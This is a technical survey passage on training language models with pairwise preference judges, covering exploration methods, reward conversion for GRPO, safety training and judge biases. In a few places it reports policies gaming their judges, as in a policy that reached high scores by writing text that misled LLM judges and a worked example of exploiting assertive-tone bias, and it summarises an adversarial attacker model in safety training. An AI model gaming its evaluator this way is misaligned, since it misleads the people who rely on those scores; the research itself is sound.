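Sampling from the current policy can't produce a verdict on a response that the policy almost never writes. Nan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, construct a case in which INPO misses such a response. With n samples in each of T rounds, INPO stays far from equilibrium with probability at least 1 − δ as long as

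4n(T + 1) ≤ δ exp(1/(4β))

For a 90% chance of failure, δ is 0.1. With β = 0.05, the condition allows fewer than four samples, so it is no obstacle, but with β = 0.01 it allows about 1.8 billion. This is a worst case, so real training may not need so many samples, but it shows that repeatedly sampling from the latest policy isn't always enough.

One earlier method, XPO, compares a response from the current policy with one from the reference policy. It adds a term to the DPO loss that lowers the probability of the reference policy's responses, which leaves more probability for new ones. XPO's analysis assumes that each response has a reward, so it doesn't cover cyclic preferences.

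Nan and colleagues propose exploratory Nash preference optimisation (ENPO) for general preferences. It trains a second policy, the explorer, to find opponents in parts of the preference game that the data covers poorly. Each pair contains one response from an earlier version of the main policy and one from the explorer. These pairs don't meet the condition for INPO's fixed target, so ENPO instead estimates each response's win rate against the current policy. It also adds a term that rewards the policy for keeping its own recent responses likely, which stops the exploration from destabilising training.

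ENPO removes the exponential dependence on 1/β, but it requires estimating win rates, which INPO avoids. Nan and colleagues developed a practical version, DENPO, and used it to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. DENPO consistently scored higher than the methods they compared it with, using the same amount of compute.

Choosing informative examples doesn't always help. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) compared three ways of choosing responses for expert feedback, which then went into an automatic grader's prompt. The responses were chosen at random, by how much the grader's scores varied when repeated, or by how far its scores were from the true reward. Results differed less between these methods than between two grading prompts written from the same examples. The experiment used single responses, so pairs may behave differently,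 but random selection is a sensible baseline for more elaborate methods.

### Ties, failed queries and two bad responses

When the judge declares a tie in INPO's knockout, the first response wins. All eight responses come from the same policy in no particular order, so this works like a coin toss. If one of them came from a stronger model and was always listed first, it would win every tie.

Dropping ties exaggerates preferences. Suppose A wins 40% of its comparisons with B, B wins 20%, and 40% are ties. Counting a tie as half a win for each gives A a win rate of 60%, while dropping ties gives it 67%. With INPO's loss, dropping ties makes the average target two thirds larger. Recording each tied pair twice at half weight, once with each response as the winner, keeps A's win rate at 60%.

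Failed queries are more of a problem in a tournament than in a single comparison. If each query has a 1% chance of failing, about 10% of eight-response knockouts will include at least one failure. The software can repeat the query, but a deterministic judge will fail again. Dropping the prompt is then safer than inventing a winner, which would advance to later matches.

The oracle also has to pick a winner when both responses are bad. If only 5% of a policy's answers to hard questions are correct, a pair of samples contains a correct answer for about 10% of prompts, and eight samples contain one for about 34%. For the remaining prompts, the winner is the more appealing wrong answer. In theory, training on such pairs does no harm if the policy also writes good responses often enough, because a bad response loses to those and its overall win rate stays low. If good responses never appear in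 the data, the bad response has no such losses to offset its wins.

One remedy is to require the winner to pass an absolute test as well. Hugging Face's TRL library has binary judges that check whether a single response meets a condition, and a class that combines several judges and passes a response only if they all do. This filtering is also a form of selection, but it can keep false or unsafe winners out of the dataset. Another remedy is to add a response from a stronger model, as Rosset and colleagues did with GPT-4.

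### Reversed labels

A mistake in the label format can turn every winner into a loser. Hugging Face's documentation for TRL contained one in October 2024, in an example of a custom judge meant to prefer shorter responses. The code decides each pair with this expression:

```python
0 if len(completion[0]) > len(completion[1]) else 1
```

In TRL, 0 means the first response wins, so the code picks the first response when it is longer. In one of the documentation's two examples, the judge compares "Paris" with "The capital of France is Paris." and picks the full sentence. The page lists the output for both examples as `[0, 1]`, but the code returns `[1, 0]`. Changing `>` to `<` fixes the error. It was still in the documentation for the version 1.0 release candidate, though later releases may have corrected it.

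The same documentation calls the output of TRL's ranking judges "ranks", but explains `[1, 2, 0]` as an order in which the second response is best, the third is next and the first is worst. Read as ranks, the list would mean that the first response came second, the second came last and the third came first. A developer who read it that way would record the best response as the worst.

Numerical rewards can have the same problem. In *Help understanding GRPO quick start in docs*, a user on Hugging Face's forum points out that a TRL example meant to reward responses of about 20 characters rewards the distance from 20 instead. A 20-character response gets 0 and a 500-character response gets 480.

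Developers can't detect reversed labels from the training loss, because a policy can learn the opposite preference just as easily. If only some labels are reversed, perhaps because one of several data sources uses a different convention, the training signal gets weaker. With 10% of labels reversed at random, the average target under INPO's loss shrinks by 20%, and with half of them reversed it falls to zero. Developers can catch these errors before training by running the whole labelling process on a few pairs with obvious winners, in both orders, and reading the text in the winner's column.

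## Verdicts as the reward in reinforcement learning

Many developers train language models with policy-gradient algorithms, which raise or lower the probability of each sampled response according to its numerical reward. A reward model outputs this number directly, but a pairwise oracle only picks the winner of each pair, so developers first have to convert its verdicts into rewards.

### What GRPO does with a reward

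GRPO, the algorithm that trained several of the reasoning judges, is also a common choice for training the policy itself. It takes a group of responses to each prompt, often 8 or 16, and converts their rewards into advantages:

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If four responses have rewards of 6, 4, 4 and 2, their advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Every token in a response shares that response's advantage. The update raises the probability of tokens with positive advantages and lowers the probability of tokens with negative advantages, within limits that keep each step small. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a token's probability stops rising once it is 30% higher than when the policy wrote the response, and stops falling once it is 20% lower.

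PPO needs a second model to predict how much reward responses to a prompt usually receive. GRPO instead uses the average reward of a group of responses to the same prompt, so only a response's standing within its group matters. Adding 10 to every reward, or doubling them all, changes nothing. This suits an oracle that can only compare responses, but GRPO still needs one number per response.

### Turning winners into numbers

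When the oracle compares two responses to a prompt, the winner can get a reward of +1 and the loser −1. The update then raises the winner's log-probability and lowers the loser's with equal weight. Online DPO makes the same update, multiplied by β/2, while the policy still equals the reference policy. DPO's update shrinks as the policy favors the winner over the loser more strongly than the reference policy does, but the ±1 rewards stay the same size as long as the oracle keeps picking the same winner.

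With a larger group, the oracle can compare every response with one shared opponent. *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) picks this opponent at random from the group. A response gets +1 if it beats the opponent and −1 otherwise, and the method uses these scores directly as the advantages. Jia and colleagues argue that the advantages average zero because the opponent is as likely to be strong as weak. As written, their formula makes the average slightly below zero, because it gives −1 for ties and for the opponent's comparison with itself.

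The rewards in a single group can still be mostly positive or mostly negative. If the opponent happens to be the best response, all the others get −1, including good ones. Jia and colleagues therefore discard a prompt when at least 13 of its 16 rewards have the same sign.

The opponent can also come from outside the group. One baseline in *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a judge compare each response with a high-quality reference answer. If the reference is much better than anything the policy can write, every response loses and the policy learns nothing from the group under GRPO. Jia and colleagues considered using the best response from the previous round as the opponent, but found that the policy soon surpassed it.

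The most thorough conversion compares all the pairs in the group. Each response's reward is its share of wins:

reward of y_i = (number of other responses that y_i beats) / (G − 1)

Here G is the size of the group. In a group of eight, a response that beats five of the other seven gets 0.71. The shares always average one half, because each comparison produces exactly one win. (Liu and colleagues give the average as zero, but GRPO subtracts it in any case.)

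### The expected win rate returns

The share of wins estimates the expected win rate, P(y ≻ π), because the other responses in the group are random samples from the policy. With seven verdicts, its standard error is at most 0.19. SPPO estimates win rates in much the same way, while the winner-only losses avoid calculating them.

A single verdict against a random rival also estimates the expected win rate, but with more noise than an average over several verdicts. If a win counts +1 and a loss −1, a response that wins with probability P(y ≻ π) has an average reward of 2P(y ≻ π) − 1. For response A in the running example, whose expected win rate is 0.633, this is 0.267. Policy-gradient training can work with such noisy rewards because the errors tend to cancel over many prompts, much as the winner-only losses recover win rates from many separate verdicts. Extra comparisons make each update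 more reliable, but the reward is right on average even with one.

GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which complicates this. Suppose the oracle ranks eight responses consistently. Their shares of wins run from 1 down to 0, with a standard deviation of 0.33, so the best response has an advantage of 1.53. It would have the same advantage whether it was far better than the others or barely better.

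Now suppose that the eight responses are equally good and the oracle in effect tosses a coin for each pair. The shares bunch closer to one half, with a typical standard deviation of 0.19. Dividing by this smaller standard deviation amplifies the noise, so a response that wins five of its seven comparisons by luck has an advantage of about 1.1, compared with 0.65 for a response with the same record in the consistent group.

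### How many comparisons a group needs

The cost of a training step depends on how many pairs the oracle compares.

| Comparisons | Queries for 8 responses | Queries for 16 responses | Verdicts per response in a group of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate pairs | 4 | 8 | 1 |
| One opponent from the group | 7 | 15 | 1, but 7 for the opponent |
| One opponent from outside | 8 | 16 | 1 |
| Neighbours in a circle | 8 | 16 | 2 |
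| All pairs | 28 | 120 | 7 |

Separate pairs are the cheapest, but a shared opponent gives every response the same test, which makes rewards within a group easier to compare.

Liu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 policy using verdicts on every pair of responses in groups of eight. On the same hardware, this took about six times as long as training with a judge that scored one response at a time. Their longest runs with the scoring judge took about 120 hours. Pairwise versions of those runs would have taken about a month, so they kept the pairwise experiments small. The policy scored 86.2% on a benchmark's hard prompts, close to the 86.8% scored by OpenAI's o3, but it did so by learning to write text that misled LLM judges.

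The circular comparison scheme comes from NVIDIA's technical report *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025). Each training step used 128 prompts with 16 responses each, so comparing all pairs would have taken 15,360 queries to a reasoning judge with 235 billion parameters. NVIDIA instead compared each response with the next, and the last with the first, which took 2,048 queries. Each response appeared once in first position and once in second, which helps offset any preference for one position.

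Two win-or-lose verdicts would make a crude reward, because an average response could beat two weak neighbours. NVIDIA's judge therefore reads both responses and also gives each a helpfulness score from 1 to 5. A response's reward is its average score across its two comparisons. When the scores in a comparison tie, they are adjusted using the judge's verdict, which runs from 1 (the first response is far better) to 6 (the second is far better). If both responses score 4 and the verdict is 2, the first response's score becomes 5.5 and the second's 2.5.

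During training, the policy's responses quickly grew longer, mostly in the reasoning before the answer, which the judge never saw. NVIDIA added a bonus for responses that were short relative to others in their group, and an extra bonus for the shortest if it was also among the best. Verbosity fell by 30% without a loss of accuracy.

NVIDIA returned to comparing all pairs for a later model, to ensure high-quality training signals according to *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026). Other parts of the training also changed, so the two reports don't show how much the extra comparisons helped. *ArenaRL* (2026), which trains agents on open-ended tasks, uses the share of wins over all pairs as the standard for evaluating tournaments that use fewer comparisons. It describes all-pairs comparison as impractical for training with large groups. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026), which trains models to write long texts,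 also uses all-pairs rewards as a baseline.

### Creative writing without a reward model

Creative writing has no correct answer to check a response against. *UniCreative* (2026) argues that comparisons suit it better than scores because they match how people judge writing and reduce the variation caused by differences in prompt difficulty. The second advantage matters less with GRPO, which already adjusts for prompt difficulty by subtracting the group's average reward. Comparisons can still help if the judge uses its scoring scale inconsistently across responses.

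*Writing-Zero* tested pairwise rewards on Chinese writing tasks. Jia and colleagues, at Alibaba, trained a 32-billion-parameter judge that writes its own criteria for each pair, discusses both texts and scores them from 0 to 10. The policy's reward depends only on which text scores higher. They trained the policy from a model that had received no supervised fine-tuning. For comparison, they also trained the same starting model using GRPO and a conventional reward model.

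On a set of 211 writing requests, the starting model scored 1.23, the policy trained with the reward model scored 2.83, and the policy trained on verdicts scored 3.84. The scores came from a separate reward model fitted to human preferences on the same set. The policy trained on verdicts also added less text explaining why its answer was good, with an average of 58 units of length per response compared with 417.

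On a public benchmark, however, the policy trained with the reward model scored higher, 8.87 to 8.29. Jia and colleagues discount this result because that policy's output had become largely unreadable, and the benchmark's automatic scoring did not penalise this.

They also trained a model that had already learned to write through supervised fine-tuning. Human evaluators preferred the version trained on verdicts to this starting model in 47 of 166 cases, preferred the starting model in 13, and found the rest equal. They preferred the verdict-trained version to one trained with a reward model in 28 cases and the reward-model version in 18, with 120 ties, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

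The pairwise judge trained the better policy, although it was less accurate than the reward model on held-out preferences (57.5% against 64.7% for cultural and creative writing). Accuracy on a fixed dataset therefore didn't predict policy quality in this experiment. But the two systems also differed in their training data, their use of written reasoning and the algorithm that trained the policy, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of comparing responses.

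### A pairwise judge in safety training

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* reports a comparison from safety training in which only the judge changes. Paulus and colleagues train two language models together in a system called AdvGame. The defender is the model they want to make safe. The attacker rewrites harmful and harmless requests so that the defender mistakes one kind for the other. The two models have separate parameters and objectives.

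The judge sees the original request and two of the defender's responses to the rewritten version. If the request is harmless, the judge picks the response that complies better. If the request is harmful, it picks the better deflection, meaning a response that avoids the harmful content and offers safe information on a related subject. If the rewriting changed the request's meaning, neither choice would be informative, so each response has a 50% chance of winning.

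Paulus and colleagues chose a pairwise judge because language models are often poor at giving accurate scores but better at choosing between two responses. They argue that scores are especially hard to check in safety, where there is no ground truth, people disagree about what counts as a violation, and the same score may mean different things in different contexts. A policy trained on these scores can exploit those inconsistencies.

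The main version of AdvGame turns each verdict into a preference pair and uses it to update the defender with the DPO loss, with β = 0.1. Another version uses IPO's squared loss instead. In both, the responses come from a copy of the defender whose parameters are a running average of the defender's recent parameters. Paulus and colleagues suggest that using this copy makes training more stable by smoothing out sudden changes.

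A 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model served as the judge for training the 7-billion-parameter version. Training cut the share of prompts that drew a harmful answer from 31.6% to 4.7% on the benchmark HarmBench and from 69.6% to 8.5% on WildJailbreak. The trained model still complied with 94.4% of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts, down from 100% before training. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, training cut harmful answers on WildJailbreak from 58.6% to 6.4%, but it also reduced compliance with harmless prompts from 98.8% to 69.9%.

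To test the judge, Paulus and colleagues had the same language model score each response separately and made the higher-scoring response the winner. The loss received a winner and a loser either way. These are the results for Qwen2.5, with two other variations for comparison:

| Training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | Do Anything Now | Arena-Hard | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise judge, DPO loss | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 | 61.3 | 30.7 |
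| Separate scores, DPO loss | 14.1 | 30.8 | 20.7 | 56.3 | 29.2 |
| Pairwise judge, no averaged copy | 19.9 | 49.5 | 25.0 | 60.6 | 27.3 |
| Separate scores, GRPO | 14.9 | 22.3 | 31.7 | 51.5 | 29.3 |

The first three columns of results give the percentage of prompts that led to a harmful answer, so lower is better. The last two measure helpfulness and instruction following, where higher is better.

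Separate scoring at least doubled the rate of harmful answers on all three safety benchmarks and also reduced helpfulness. Validation rewards during training appeared higher with separate scoring, but they weren't comparable between runs because each run used its own judge to calculate them.

Removing the averaged copy of the defender harmed safety even more than changing the judge did, so a good oracle didn't make up for a poor way of sampling responses. With separate scores, the GRPO and DPO versions were about equally unsafe, averaging 23% and 22% over the three safety benchmarks, while the pairwise version averaged 8%. That fits the view that the judge's format mattered more than the algorithm, though the GRPO version differed in other ways too. Paulus and colleagues suggest that a better-designed reward model might narrow the gap, and they don't claim that pairwise judging is always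 better.

### Sending only unfamiliar pairs to a strong judge

One way to cut the cost of comparisons is to let a small model handle most of them. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, start from the advantage used by RLOO, a policy-gradient method closely related to GRPO. Each response's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of the others in its group, which can be rewritten as an average of differences:

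advantage of y_i = average over the other responses y_j of (r(y_i) − r(y_j))

The advantages depend only on differences between rewards, which a comparison model can predict without scoring any response. Its predictions don't have to fit a single set of rewards, and in the running example they don't. The log-odds of winning are 1.39 for A over B, 0.85 for B over C and 0.41 for A over C. Averaging each response's log-odds against the other two still gives advantages of 0.90 for A, −0.27 for B and −0.63 for C. Because these are averages of log-odds rather than wins, a near-certain win counts for much more than a narrow one.

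The comparison model, built from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, also estimates its own uncertainty. The estimate grows as the model's internal representation of a pair gets farther from those of its training pairs. A stronger judge can help with an unfamiliar pair, but it can't settle one on which people really disagree.

Xu and colleagues argue that uncertainty is harder to define for a conventional reward model's scores than for reward differences. Since only the gaps between rewards matter, two equally good reward models can give the same response very different scores, but this arbitrariness doesn't affect the difference between two rewards.

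When the uncertainty exceeds a threshold, the software sends the pair to DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, which picks a winner or declares a tie. The software converts a tie to a difference of 0 and a win to the log-odds of a probability close to 1. A probability of 99%, for example, would give a difference of 4.6, more than three times the value for an 80% preference, so DeepSeek-R1's verdicts have a large effect on the update.

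On RewardBench, routing by uncertainty was more accurate than sending the same number of pairs at random:

| Share of pairs sent to DeepSeek-R1 | Accuracy, chosen by uncertainty | Accuracy, chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| 9% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| 24% | 90.6% | 88.2% |
| 43% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| All | 92.3% | 92.3% |

DeepSeek-R1 also took longer to judge the uncertain pairs, so counting queries slightly overstates the advantage of routing by uncertainty. The method still did better in the same amount of time. Routing 24% of pairs by uncertainty took 540 seconds and reached 90.6%, while routing 43% at random took 541 seconds and reached 89.1%.

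The gains shrank when Xu and colleagues used the verdicts to train a policy, with four responses to each of about 20,000 prompts. On Arena-Hard, the starting model won 24.5% of comparisons with the benchmark's baseline. Training with the comparison model alone raised this to 28.1%. Sending the most uncertain 18% of pairs to DeepSeek-R1 raised it to 29.8%, while sending a similar number of random pairs raised it to 28.5%. Arena-Hard has only 500 prompts, so chance could account for the 1.3-point gap, although uncertainty routing also beat random routing at the two other thresholds they tried. They didn't train a policy with DeepSeek-R1 judging every pair, so we don't know how much of its benefit was lost by sending it only the uncertain ones.

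### Learning from pairs, then scoring one at a time

Song and colleagues save queries during policy training by using comparisons only to train the judge, which then scores responses one at a time. They call this method intergroup relative preference modelling (IRPM). They point out that developers who instead save queries with knockout tournaments or a single opponent haven't measured how much these shortcuts reduce performance.

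IRPM extends the Bradley–Terry model to a judge whose scores vary. The judge may write a different critique each time, so a response has a range of possible scores instead of one fixed reward. The chance that the preferred response wins becomes an average over those scores:

P(y_w ≻ y_l) = E[σ(s_w − s_l)]

Here s_w and s_l are scores the judge gives the two responses on separate occasions. Four critiques of each response give 16 pairs of scores to average.

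Using σ(s_w − s_l) directly as the judge's reward made training collapse. This reward keeps rising as the scores move apart, so it rewarded the judge for widening the gap even after it had put the responses in the right order. According to Song and colleagues, dividing by the standard deviation in GRPO may have reinforced this until the scores became extreme. Basing the reward only on which score was higher worked better. Comparing each score with the other response's average score worked best, because one odd critique then had less influence on the rewards.

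They compared judges trained on the same 21,000 human preferences, all starting from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model:

| Judge | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry reward model | 74.3% | 68.9% | 71.6% |
| Pairwise reasoning judge | 84.3% | 71.1% | 77.7% |
| IRPM | 79.6% | 74.6% | 77.1% |

IRPM nearly matches the pairwise judge on average, but the pairwise judge's lead on RM-Bench is more reliable than IRPM's lead on JudgeBench, because RM-Bench has thousands of comparisons and JudgeBench has only 350. Averaging eight scores per response raised IRPM's RM-Bench accuracy to 84.8%, which closes the gap but loses much of the saving in computation.

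Song and colleagues then used IRPM's scores to train policies on WebInstruct, an instruction dataset. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model improved from 47.9% to 54.0% on subsets of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, and scored higher than when it was trained with the pairwise judge RRM. When IRPM scored each response four times, which took as much computation as using the pairwise judges, the model reached 56.6% and also outscored a policy trained with RM-R1. A 14-billion-parameter model improved from 53.3% to 65.0%, close to the 66.6% that another group had achieved by training with the correct answers and four times as much of the data.

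These tests measure whether the policy picks the right answer, which a program could check. They show that a judge trained on comparisons can replace an answer key, but they don't test IRPM on policies for writing or conversation, where developers have the most reason to use a judge.

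## Wrong, biased and circular verdicts

A policy trained on verdicts learns the oracle's mistakes along with its preferences. Random mistakes mostly slow training, but mistakes that consistently favour the same kind of response change what the policy learns, and collecting more verdicts doesn't remove the bias.

### Random errors

Suppose the oracle names the wrong winner in a random share ε of its verdicts. A response that should win with probability P then wins with probability

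(1 − ε)P + ε(1 − P) = ε + (1 − 2ε)P

This moves every expected win rate towards one half and multiplies the gap between any two by 1 − 2ε. With ε = 0.1, the win rates of A, B and C in the running example change from 0.633, 0.467 and 0.400 to 0.607, 0.473 and 0.420. The gap between A and B falls from 0.167 to 0.133, but the order stays the same.

Without a KL penalty, such errors don't change the Nash policy. With a penalty, they have the same effect as dividing β by 1 − 2ε, so the policy stays closer to the reference policy. Training also needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many verdicts, which is 1.6 times as many for ε = 0.1 and 6.3 times as many for ε = 0.3.

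DPO's targets are based on log-odds, so the same errors affect them unevenly. With ε = 0.1, an 80% preference looks like 74%, which reduces DPO's target shift by about a quarter, while a 99% preference looks like 89%, which reduces it by more than half.

Real errors tend to cluster on difficult pairs, and when they do, even random errors can change the ranking. Suppose the oracle picks at random between A and B but judges the other pairs as before. A's win rate falls to 0.533 and B's rises to 0.567. B overtakes A because only the comparisons with C still separate them, and B does better against C.

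Repeating the same query is one way to measure random error. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) cites earlier work in which judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1. If all the disagreement came from random errors that were equally likely on every pair, win-rate gaps would shrink by about 5% at 95% agreement and 37% at 70% agreement.

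A lower temperature or a majority vote over several answers reduces this variation, but neither corrects a mistake the judge makes every time. In Norman and colleagues' tests, Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge, with a reliability coefficient of 0.992 out of 1, but also the one most influenced by the order of the responses.

### Order bias

Suppose a judge picks the better response in 80% of pairs, regardless of which response comes first, and always picks the first response in the other 20%. If the software orders the responses at random, the better response comes second in half of that 20%, so the judge mislabels 10% of all pairs.

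A fixed order can do more damage. If the software always listed the current policy's response before a rival's, the policy would win every doubtful pair and so beat an equally good rival 60% of the time.

Asking in both orders exposes the doubtful pairs, because the judge contradicts itself on each of them, but it doubles the cost. With 1,000 queries to spend, the results would be:

| | One query per pair, random order | Two queries per pair, both orders |
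|---|---|---|
| Pairs judged | 1,000 | 500 |
| Correct winner | 900 | 400 |
| Wrong winner | 100 | 0 |
| Contradictory verdicts | Not visible | 100 |

For training that averages over many pairs, random ordering and asking in both orders are almost equally good. If a verdict scores +1 when the judge favours the better response, −1 when it favours the worse one, and 0 when its two verdicts conflict, the average is 0.8 with either method. The standard error is 0.019 with random ordering and 0.018 with both orders. Random ordering is simpler when responses take little compute to generate. Asking in both orders makes more sense when they take a lot, or when a single wrong label matters, as in a knockout tournament.

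Developers could drop the contradictory pairs, but this exaggerates preferences in the same way as dropping ties. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that order bias is strongest when the responses are close in quality, so the dropped pairs would mostly be close ones. Counting them as ties keeps the evidence that the responses are close. Judging each pair in both orders still misses some errors, because a judge can pick the same wrong response both times.

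*Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) investigates a way to find contradictions with fewer queries. It trains a simple classifier on the judge's internal activations during the first query to predict whether the verdict would change if the responses swapped places. With a reliable classifier, developers could run the second query only on the pairs that need it. They would need access to the judge's activations, which commercial services rarely provide.

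Norman and colleagues measured order bias in 21 judges by showing each pair from MT-Bench in both orders. Their measure, the distance between one half and the share of wins for the response shown first, would be 0.10 for the judge in the example. It ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Newer and larger models usually did better, but GPT-5.4 scored 0.083 while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.004.

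A judge can still score zero on this average if it favours the first position on some pairs and the second on others. The flip rate, the share of pairs whose verdict changes with the order, counts both cases. Norman and colleagues measured it for 16 judges and found a median of 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, which has more difficult pairs. GPT-4o-mini's flip rate rose from 13% on MT-Bench to 38% on JudgeBench, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped less often on JudgeBench. They turned off the models' built-in reasoning, so the results may differ with reasoning on.

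Even the direction of position bias can change. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini favoured the first response in 21 of 29 questions. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used summaries, the same model favoured the second response in 83% of the cases where order affected its verdict, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 87% of such cases. A correction measured on one task could therefore make the bias worse on another, whereas random ordering works whichever position the judge favours.

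Developers can also train the judge to be consistent by rewarding it for reaching the same correct verdict in both orders. Scoring each response separately removes the effect of response order, but *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) finds that order within the scoring rubric still affects the scores. Even with the least biased judge, balancing the rubric's order instead of keeping it fixed changed which response ranked first for 21–38% of prompts.

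### Length and style

A judge may favour features that have nothing to do with its instructions, such as length or a confident tone. Recent measurements of length bias differ. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between the difference in length and the verdict, below 0.011 for all 21 judges. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), judges ranked five responses at a time, and the longer response won 53.7% of the about 149,000 pairwise comparisons implied by those rankings.

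An earlier result suggests a much larger effect. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) compared AlpacaEval's ranking of 20 models, based on GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts, with a style-adjusted ranking based on human votes. A statistical correction for length raised the correlation between the two rankings from 81% to 95%.

These figures don't measure what would happen if a policy started to pad its answers, because the responses in a benchmark come from models that weren't trained against the judge being tested. Also, longer answers may be better, so a raw correlation with length can't separate bias from quality.

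Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested the effect of style more directly. They took pairs of answers from MT-Bench and recorded which one each judge preferred. They then had a language model rewrite the losing answer to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering, without changing its factual content, and asked the judge again. The rewriting reversed the preference about 35% of the time when the judge compared the two answers, but only about 9% of the time when it scored each answer separately. The four judges were open-weight Llama and Qwen models with between 3 and 72 billion parameters, and larger models weren't consistently more resistant.

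In another test, judges had to assess only whether responses followed the formatting instructions, and both responses followed all of them. When each response was scored separately, the scores tied in 85–93% of cases, while pairwise judges declared a tie in only 2–7%, although the prompt allowed ties. Tripathi and colleagues then made some of the responses break one or more instructions and sound more assertive. Pairwise accuracy fell sharply when the response broke only one or two instructions, while the accuracy of separate scores barely changed. This happened even though the prompts told the judges to be objective and ignore length.

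A policy could exploit this bias. In the running example, suppose it learns to write C more assertively, and this reverses 35% of C's losses. C's win rate rises from 0.400 to 0.552, well above B's and almost level with A's, which falls to 0.563. Training would then make C more common, although its content hasn't improved. Once every response is assertive, the tone no longer gives any of them an advantage, but training wouldn't restore the plainer tone because a plainer response would lose.

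Other studies find comparisons more robust than scores. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) summarises earlier evidence that grading responses separately may be worse at telling models apart and more sensitive to changes of judge or prompt. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) finds that judges' scores shift considerably between languages, while their accuracy on pairs within each language changes much less. However, the study counts a pair as correct if the better response scores at least as high as the worse one. It therefore shows the benefit of comparing responses to the same prompt, which can also be done with separate scores.

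These findings are compatible because a comparison cancels errors that affect both responses equally, such as a judge's generosity in Italian or strictness about mathematics, but also draws attention to any difference between them, even one that doesn't matter. Pairwise judging therefore suits pairs with a real difference in quality better than pairs that differ mainly in style. The training method matters too, because in the AdvGame safety experiments, training with a pairwise judge produced a safer policy than training with separate scores.

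Developers can reduce style bias by judging one narrow criterion at a time, comparing responses of similar length, or correcting for length statistically. They can also rewrite a sample of losing responses, as Tripathi and colleagues did, to see which styles influence their judge before training a policy with it.

### Self-preference

Language models often favour their own responses when they act as judges, but this isn't always bias, because a strong model's response may be better. Researchers therefore test for bias using cases where the judge's response is worse. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, point out that even this test can mislead. A judge that couldn't answer a question correctly may also struggle to recognise the correct answer, and will sometimes pick its own wrong answer by chance.

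They added a control. For each question, they replaced the judge's worse response with another model's worse response and measured how often the judge preferred that one. Only the difference between the two rates counts as self-preference. For judges from the Qwen2.5 family on AlpacaEval, the results were:

| Judge's parameters | Chance of preferring its own worse response | Difference from another model's worse response |
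|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| 3 billion | 41.4% | −2.3 points |
| 7 billion | 37.6% | 4.9 points |
| 14 billion | 24.9% | 9.2 points |
| 32 billion | 22.3% | 11.9 points |

The smallest judge's accuracy was close to chance, and it showed no sign of self-preference. The larger judges made fewer mistakes, but self-preference accounted for a larger share of them. This matters because developers usually want the strongest judge they can afford.

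Roytburg and colleagues repeated four earlier studies with this control. On average, uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half the individual results were no longer statistically significant. There was little evidence that letting the judge reason before it answered helped.

Researchers still disagree about what causes the remaining bias. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) describes two explanations. Models may recognise their own writing, or they may favour any text that they find predictable. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) finds that response style and the judge's post-training data both affect the bias. If predictability is the cause, a judge will also favour other models that write as it does. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges favour models from the same family and models that behave similarly.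 Roytburg and colleagues' control subtracts the judge's preference for a similar model's response, so it could miss a preference that the judge has for both that response and its own.

The effect of self-preference on training depends on where the responses come from. If the policy writes both, the judge can't favour one because of its author. It can still favour the one closer to the judge's own style, and so can gradually pull the policy towards that style. If one response comes from the judge, self-preference can decide the winner directly. The DNO experiments carried this risk because GPT-4 wrote a response to each prompt and also scored the responses. Using a judge from an unrelated model family lowers the risk.

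### Cycles

Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 0.8. Every pair has a clear winner, but if the policy writes the three responses equally often, each has an expected win rate of (0.5 + 0.8 + 0.2)/3 = 0.5, so the ideal update changes nothing. A winner-only loss pushes each response up in one comparison and down equally in another, so its updates also cancel on average.

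That result is right if the cycle is genuine, because writing each response a third of the time is already the Nash policy, but it is wrong if the cycle comes from a mistake. Suppose A should beat C with probability 0.9, but the judge puts the probability at 0.2. With correct verdicts, the win rates would be 0.733 for A, 0.500 for B and 0.267 for C, and the Nash policy would always write A. The error on this one pair makes all three win rates equal, and the Nash policy then writes C, the worst response, a third of the time.

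Xu and colleagues measured how often LLM judges produce cycles. They took three models' responses to each AlpacaEval instruction and had a judge compare every pair in both orders. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were inconsistent for 4.0% of instructions when the models differed widely in strength and 8.5% when all three were similar. GPT-3.5-Turbo's were inconsistent for 21–23% in every case. Deciding the three comparisons by coin toss would produce a cycle 25% of the time, so the weaker judge did little better than chance.

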